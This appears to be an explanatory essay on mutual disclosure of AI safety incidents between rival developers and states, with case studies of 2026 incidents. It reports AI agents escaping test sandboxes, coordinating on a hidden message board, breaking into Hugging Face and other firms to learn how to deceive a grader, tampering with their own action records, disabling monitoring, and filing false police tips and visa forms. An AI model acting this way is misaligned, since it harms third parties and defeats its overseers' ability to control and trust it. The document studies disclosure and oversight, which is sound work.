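# Mutual disclosure of AI safety incidents between rival developers and states

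## What mutual disclosure is, and why it is called a minimal measure

Mutual disclosure of AI safety incidents is a proposed arrangement in which rival frontier developers or states tell outsiders when one of their AI systems has done serious harm or escaped its limits, and expect their rivals to do the same. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The states are mainly the United States and China.

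Events in 2026 gave the idea some urgency. The US and Chinese governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024, a gap that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called remarkable (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to resume them. Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

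### Incidents, near misses and races

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. In the best-known example, from July 2026, OpenAI's agent software (AI that carries out tasks by itself) broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A near miss is an event that causes no harm, or crosses no limit, but easily could have. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) describes a likely near miss. During cybersecurity testing, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a sealed-off space for experiments, but Thorbecke mentions no damage.

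Some definitions of "incident" include near misses, while others are much narrower. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts only a discrete event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, and would also exclude a loophole that a model found during a test. Rivals will find a narrow definition easier to accept, but they will learn less from the disclosures it requires.

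Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to give up caution for speed because each fears the others will reach the goal first. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed this reasoning in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes him and urges the two governments to discuss slowing down together.

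### Four acts and four routes

Disclosure means passing facts about an incident to anyone outside the organisation where it happened, and the word covers acts with quite different effects.

Reporting means that a developer gives the facts to a public authority, usually because a law requires it and often in confidence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI asked the US Congress to require developers to report in writing whenever a model circumvents security controls. Notification is a prompt warning from one government to another. Karson and Koh prefer that word for messages between Washington and Beijing because "reporting" suggests a regulator with the power to demand it, whereas the channel they propose would be voluntary. Publication makes the facts available to everyone. Independent investigation means that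 people who do not answer to the developer, but can see its records, look into the causes.

Investigation produces facts, while the other three acts only pass them on. A company can publish an account that nobody outside has checked, and an investigator can reach findings that only a regulator reads. Incident accounts also differ from the safety reports that developers release with new models, which describe tests made beforehand but not what went wrong later. Thorbecke (2026) noted in December, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that the Chinese company Tencent had included outside evaluations of its Hy4 model in an 81-page report of this type.

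Information about an incident can be shared in four ways. Developers can report it to governments. They can also share it privately with each other, so that a competitor can fix the same weakness without the public hearing of it. States can notify other states, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for this in September 2026. Finally, the developer or someone else can tell the public. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, itself disclosed the attack, and its chief executive later wondered aloud what would have happened if the company had kept quiet.

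The routes depend on one another, because a government cannot warn a rival about an event that its own companies have hidden from it. Karson and Koh concede that domestic incident reporting remains underdeveloped in both countries, but they would build the channel anyway because mature reporting systems might take too long to develop. Confidential reporting has the opposite limitation, since it can fully inform a government without informing any rival.

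### The proposal

In its simplest form, mutual disclosure means that each rival investigates its own incidents under its own law and publishes them. It requires no limits on model capabilities, no foreign inspections of laboratories, and no treaty. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test, Chinese investigators would establish the causes and publicly release the findings, and Americans would do the same for an American agent. Each side relies on the other to reciprocate, and the only penalty for not disclosing is that the other side may stop disclosing too.

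Several writers have argued for parts of this. Daniel Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, wanted the two countries to share the science of identifying and analysing incidents, but ruled out shared rules or harmonised laws. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution asked for the sharing of "limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents," and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* quotes him with approval. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recommended direct conversations about the incidents each government has observed and the lessons it drew from them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish "coordination", where parties pursue a common goal independently and in parallel, from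 "collaboration", where they do the work jointly. All of these proposals are near the coordination end.

Supporters regard mutual disclosure as the least that rivals could agree on, because they would give up very little of what they guard. It would not change who is ahead in the AI race. It also needs no common judge, which the history of US-China agreements suggests is important. Kimmel recalls the 2015 pledge by both governments not to support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their own companies. The pledge was short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Each state also has selfish reasons to want the information. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI that spread chaos across China could threaten Communist Party rule, and that Beijing probably fears a rushed American model more than any Chinese one. Xiao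 adds that distrust could lead either government to mistake an accidental AI cyber-event for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

The alternatives require larger concessions. Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities draw on sensitive national security information, so sharing the results can expose secrets. Outside verification would require each side to open models, computing sites or records to people it does not control. A pause, or even a slower pace, would affect who is ahead, and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

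Experienced negotiators have low expectations for government talks on AI. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial expert dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for such talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful on nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, so it shows little more than that people who have negotiated with Chinese officials expect less from talks.

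However, "minimal" describes confidential notification between governments better than it describes publication. Karson and Koh call voluntary notification "among the lowest-cost instruments available to either government", but they mean a confidential technical channel between officials. Publication is a greater burden, and most of it falls on the developer. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, US state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI.

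### Visibility in place of trust

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published in July by Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for modest aims. Sheehan (2026) calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". He argues that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that the most important decisions will happen inside each country. In his view, each side will reduce risks when it believes its own security requires that, whatever the other does. Contact between them can still make both countries' systems safer and show each side what precautions the other takes.

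The second of these bears on the race. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's testing or guardrails will assume the rival has dropped safety altogether to win. They can then use that assumption to justify dropping it at home. Even incomplete information about the rival's practices makes this harder to justify.

According to Sheehan, a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. Americans cannot take Chinese officials' word that they take a risk "very seriously". But such conversations can make each side more confident that the other understands the risk, without requiring either to assume good intentions. An honest account of an incident and its causes could provide similar evidence, although a reader cannot question a document as a negotiator questions a counterpart.

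Sheehan goes beyond mutual disclosure by proposing that the countries share approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities. Sheehan admits that the line between testing for a capability and building it can be thin, but suggests as a rule of thumb that Americans should probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Sheehan's plan is less demanding than mutual disclosure in another respect, because limited exchanges between officials or experts would be enough, without any publication.

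Thorbecke (2026) took up the argument in a Bloomberg column of 10 September, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. The column quotes Sheehan, so the two are not independent sources, but it takes the idea closer to disclosure. For Thorbecke, success in the coming talks would mean that each side could see what the other fears and how it is responding, well enough "to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration." Thorbecke calls transparency the obvious place to start and uses the Hugging Face disclosure as the example.

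Both writers want safety kept out of the bargaining over tariffs and chips. Sheehan's reason is that a government that works on safety only as a concession to a foreign power will do it half-heartedly. Thorbecke's reason is Chinese suspicion of safety talks. Commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV had warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. A measure that each country carries out under its own law gives less reason for that fear than one that begins with American rules.

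Developers still differed in how much they disclosed when Thorbecke wrote. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the previous year, according to the research group Concordia AI. An earlier review of thirty companies, the American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks from their products. If an exchange began under these conditions, most of the information would at first come from American firms.

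### Why trust between developers matters

The theory is older for companies. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set it out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They start from a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its rivals' prospects worsen, and they cut theirs to keep up. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products. The paper uses "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of care, and companies that do so can still compete in everything else.

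They describe the choice with four payoffs. A developer receives *a* if both it and its rival take care, *b* if it alone takes care, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the rival's taking care, then care is the rational choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Each of the five factors that favour cooperation changes one term. OpenAI's shorter companion piece, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives everyday examples.

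| Factor | What changes | Illustration from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises: the rival seems likelier to take care | Companies show what they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | *a* rises: care by everyone pays more | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | *b* rises: a careful company loses less to a careless one | EU rules on lead-free solder keep violators out of the market |
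| Low advantage | *c* falls: a lone corner-cutter gains less | A non-standard USB connector fits almost nothing |
| Shared downside | *d* falls: carelessness by everyone costs more | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up a body to evaluate one another's plants |

A made-up example shows when trust can change a developer's decision. Let *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2. The developer does better by taking care if it thinks the probability *p* that its rival will also take care is above two-thirds, so information that raises *p* from one half to three quarters changes its decision. Now suppose *c* rises to 5 because coming first has become a much bigger prize. The developer then does better by cutting corners at every value of *p*, so only a change in the payoffs, for instance through regulation or liability, would change its decision.

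Disclosure most directly affects *p*. Askell and colleagues stress that what companies reveal about their intentions and actions affects whether others will cooperate with them, and that trust and distrust each build on themselves. They expect openness to work best when the parties increase it gradually, because each step then offers little temptation to cheat. They do not recommend full transparency, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and they would let developers withhold private data and systems that are easy to misuse.

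This conflicts less with Sheehan's dismissal of trust than it seems to. Sheehan means faith in a rival's word, while Askell and colleagues mean a probability, which good evidence about a rival's conduct can raise without any faith. Evidence can also lower that probability. An incident report is bad news about the company that issues it, and a competitor may conclude that the company is candid or that it is careless. Askell and colleagues do not settle which reading would prevail. Their 2019 argument is theoretical and assumes at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first, which they acknowledge may not exist.

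### The objection that a weak measure changes little

If rivals accept disclosure because they give up nothing they value, it may not change their behaviour. Kimmel, who favours talks, says both governments may wish "to talk but do nothing", whether to fill out a summit document, look responsible or stall binding rules. The Center for American Progress has a similar concern about companies. According to Reuters, Washington had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, which the think tank considered insufficient after the summer's incidents. Thorbecke, writing in October, complained that an incident channel is "inherently retroactive". Sheehan grants that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient".

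In a footnote about other industries, Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate the American nuclear operators' body above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. This is probably because a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can impose sanctions. No such authority enforces mutual disclosure between countries. There may be one within each country, because a developer that hides an incident could be breaking national law. The strength of the whole arrangement would then depend on how good those laws are.

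Supporters reply that small exchanges can lead to larger ones. Kimmel hopes that regular information sharing will lay a foundation for more ambitious arrangements, and Xiao would begin with only designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Neither can yet point to an AI agreement that developed this way. The objection would be much weaker if disclosure revealed facts that a developer would otherwise have kept to itself, and if a rival changed its practice because of them.

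## The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. Agents escaped from the test and were inside Hugging Face's servers from 11 to 13 July 2026 without OpenAI noticing. Most of the remaining details came out over the four months after Hugging Face's disclosure, through several reports and a lawsuit.

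### The victim's report and OpenAI's admission

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still working out what the intruder had taken. An autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys that give access to the company's services). Hugging Face had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access keys. It did not know whose model had been used, and the two possibilities it mentioned were both wrong: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or a freely downloadable model that had none.

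The report was useful to other defenders even though it did not identify a culprit. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run. It recommended that others have such a model ready before they need it.

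OpenAI took four more days to discover that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had accessed OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nothing at first linked this to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the same account and the address of an OpenAI server.

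OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, including the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had lowered their safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. It described its findings as preliminary and said the models had gone to Hugging Face to cheat by getting the solutions to the test.

### Five weeks of questions

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that researchers and AI executives wanted far more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying that the company was still investigating. Arnold and Llerena (2026) observed in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that some of the public questions came from employees of OpenAI's competitors. Rivals also test their models for hacking ability, so they had a practical interest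 in the answers.

Hugging Face released a second, technical account on 29 July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's update the day before had consisted of seven bullet points. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

The most damaging part of OpenAI's 37-page August report describes warning signs in the weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They repaired the service, and the hacking tests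 resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem did not realise what the message board meant. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

Only OpenAI could have supplied these facts, and they reflect worse on it than anything Hugging Face had published. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's and noted that it omitted the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

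### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine some of the evidence. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. The three had spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

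OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at some length. The investigators could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model that had done most of the hacking. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied the fuller set after the investigators noted that the data was incomplete.

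Roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation were communicating on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, according to METR. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task.

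The investigators corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. Perhaps 30 to 40% of ExploitGym problems are impossible to solve in the permitted way. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answers anyway. But they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained an answer and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

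A rival developer that had read only the July announcement might have concentrated on keeping test solutions out of reach. After reading METR's account, it would also have reason to check its own tests for impossible problems and for agents trying to deceive the grader. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning was always about deceiving the automated scorer, never people.

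The terms of access kept the inquiry narrow. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done, or how well OpenAI carried out its own investigation and repairs. The inquiry also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The period under study ended on 13 July, before the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into an incident of this kind could take weeks or months.

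OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained over a hundred quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. METR states that OpenAI cut nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR adds in a footnote that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected its drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to be gentle with it, and METR deserves credit for admitting this pressure.

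The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and their summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agents under review. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. The number of agents on the board is probably more reliable than the account of those agents' reasoning, because the investigators could trace a sample of messages back to the transcripts.

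### An episode that OpenAI had not disclosed

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed another episode. They had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history.

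OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public. CTech noted that OpenAI spoke only after a Reuters report and did not explain the delay. The company conceded that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand" and promised a framework for reporting such incidents. According to Fortune (2026), the framework would cover training and evaluation as well as models in use.

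### California's lawsuit

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" and reports that the company responded by locking away the unreleased model, delaying its most advanced training runs and restricting its agents' internet access. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued the company on 16 November.

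In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from that conduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

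According to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had disclosed only 27 to the public. The total depends on what the company and the state each count as losing control, and it does not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of letters.

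OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including the published reports, stronger safeguards and continued cooperation with the attorney general. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had notified the affected organisations.

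The two sides also differ on who discovered the problem. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI said in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. OpenAI's later timeline partly supports both versions, since an internal alert started the investigation but Hugging Face's evidence confirmed what the agents had done.

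### What outsiders learned, and from whom

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim | An AI agent system of unknown origin had broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI, the developer | The agents were OpenAI's, and were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The unreleased model was a research prototype; agents had also entered four accounts on other services |
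| 29 July | Hugging Face | The technical course of the intrusion, with evidence from the victim's systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | The agents had coordinated through a message board, and the activity leading to the attack began in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Staff had missed earlier warnings; agents had copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face and later broken into OpenAI's own systems |
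| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, the investigators | How many agents took part, their main motive and their attempts to falsify records |
| 4 September | Independent researchers | Agents had also filled a dormant wiki with posts |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 losses of control |

In July Arnold and Llerena collected a dozen questions that OpenAI's first announcement had left open, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. The August reports answered several. Neither model was "helpful-only", meaning trained to comply with any request. OpenAI had detected the activity six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, it had seen similar behaviour before, and it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Other questions remained wholly or partly unanswered after August:

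- **How hard was the test environment to escape, and had OpenAI secured it adequately?** OpenAI has described the environment, but the investigators agreed not to assess its safeguards.
- **What prompts and incentives did the agents have?** The instructions allowed only one way of solving each problem, but OpenAI's report does not include their wording. OpenAI says that training had reinforced similar cheating, which the investigators did not examine.
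- **How difficult was it to regain control?** OpenAI reported most of the model family shut down by 23 July, then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. No outsider has assessed the response.
- **How quickly did OpenAI alert everyone affected?** The date is public for Hugging Face. For the other services, OpenAI said in late July only that it would continue to notify their owners.
- **When will work on the models resume, and under what safeguards?** OpenAI says that it will decide case by case.
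- **Is any of the harm continuing?** OpenAI has seen no evidence of wider damage at the other services, but this was outside the investigators' remit.
- **What is still uncertain about the models' abilities and risks?** Nobody outside OpenAI has tested the prototype.

The lawsuit adds a further question: what happened in the more than fifty incidents that OpenAI had not made public?

### How much depended on luck

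If Hugging Face had repaired its servers and kept quiet, OpenAI would probably still have found out that something was wrong. The alert of 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems and did not depend on Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's staff would then have found the stolen credentials and could have asked Hugging Face about them in private.

The public might never have heard of the break-in. California officials said that it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, although OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Publication would therefore have depended largely on OpenAI, which had chosen not to publish the wiki episode. Without the publicity in July, METR probably would not have investigated, and the warnings that OpenAI missed probably would not have become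 public.

OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting responsibility one day after it linked itself to the break-in, before it had finished investigating. But Hugging Face already had the address of an OpenAI server in its records, so silence would have been risky. The quick admission is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the victim had no idea who was responsible.

Luck mattered most in who the victim was. Hugging Face is an AI company with automated detection and staff who could run their own models on the evidence, and it was willing to publish within days. DSEwiki was nearly abandoned, and its 17,000 posts became known publicly only because outside researchers went looking. A bank or a hospital might have detected an intrusion just as quickly but preferred to deal with it privately.

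Disclosure worked much better after 16 July. Hugging Face's evidence helped OpenAI identify its own agents, outsiders kept pressing for a fuller account, and the investigators corrected the earlier account of the motive. As a result, OpenAI changed its testing, which hindered its research somewhat.

The lawsuit could make other developers more reluctant to disclose warnings they missed. OpenAI's August report contains some of the best evidence for Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable, and Boone notes that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents could disable monitoring. But Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly concealed, and he learned of the 80 incidents by asking OpenAI directly. Investigators could also question a developer that stays silent.

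## Voluntary disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google, July to October 2026

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July gave its competitors a reason to check whether their own models had done anything similar. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic published long accounts on its own initiative, while Meta and Google confirmed what journalists had found.

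### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic began reviewing the records of its hacking tests on 23 July and by the next day had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. In each test, a Claude model had to find a piece of secret information in a simulated network, and its instructions stated that it had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the model could in fact reach the internet.

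Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 placed malicious software in a public library of code for about an hour, during which 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

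In July Anthropic described these events as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning that the fault lay mostly in the test set-up and not in the models' dispositions. It said the research model's decision to stop gave it "cautious optimism". On 9 September Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It now found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it called biased reasoning. When its researchers replayed the research model's run from various points, the model usually went on attacking, so the stop may have been luck. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July.

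Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The outside investigators later corrected the motive given in OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in. Both early announcements were fairly accurate about what had happened but unreliable about why. A competitor that read only Anthropic's July post would have known to check its test environments for open internet connections but would have had little reason to examine its models for biased reasoning.

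The September assessment added a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed the records, and its staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It had not yet studied the January break-in in depth. METR agreed to investigate all four break-ins over an initial eight weeks. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations and most of the transcripts, but published the full record of the Mythos 5 case with light redactions.

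### A case that a government tester found

Anthropic had less control over another case. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on its own trials of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time, so a faulty connection could not explain the incident.

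Anthropic acknowledged the case on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and promised a closer analysis. It released that analysis on 23 October, 80 days after AISI's report, together with an independent report on AISI's website. The delay mattered less than it would have in July, because AISI had already told the public. When an outside tester is free to publish, the developer no longer decides whether an incident is disclosed.

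### Meta and Google confirm press reports

Meta's case became public on 5 August through the news site The Information. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with the first report and received separate confirmation from Meta.

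Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the model's internet access, Gold reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Anthropic, which used the same test supplier, had written that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, a report for American public radio. The statement did not name the victim, and it gave other developers little information beyond the supplier's name and the general type of error.

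Google confirmed the incident on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that this too was a test run by Irregular, and that the models reportedly took no information from the systems they entered. The criticism was about timing, as in the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), which continues "and Google kept it quiet for months". The public learned of the break-ins about four months after they happened, but how long Google kept quiet depends on when the company found out.

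### Anthropic's October account

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on less serious behaviour. It covers four kinds of action: running commands on someone else's server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and evading limits on the models' tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had done minimal harm. It presented the report as part of a plan to publish such findings more often, without waiting for a new model release. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the company also restricted some types of internet access during testing.

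In the most prominent case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

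Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, saying that this could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. It had, however, briefed the White House and notified every agency concerned. Anthropic's account omitted the number of visa applications, but a State Department official gave the figure to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the same day as the account. Affected private organisations that ask for anonymity are less likely to supply missing details.

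The report is consistent with Anthropic's September statement that it had found no further cases, since that statement covered only events as severe as the four break-ins. But it shows how much a company's disclosures depend on where it sets the threshold for severity. A form filed by mistake would be easy to leave out of an incident report, yet many such cases together may be better evidence of how a model usually behaves than one dramatic intrusion.

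### Measuring delay: the Philadelphia tip

The October report also included a false tip to the police. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, where the model filled in the witness form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms.

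The dates are unusually complete, and they can be set beside those of Anthropic's other cases.

| Case | When it happened (2026) | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Three break-ins | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still unreached on the 30th | 30 July |
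| Fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

Anthropic detected the false homicide tip in Philadelphia after 72 days and told the police nine days later. The public learned of it two days after that, first from the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) carried the police statement before Anthropic had published its report.

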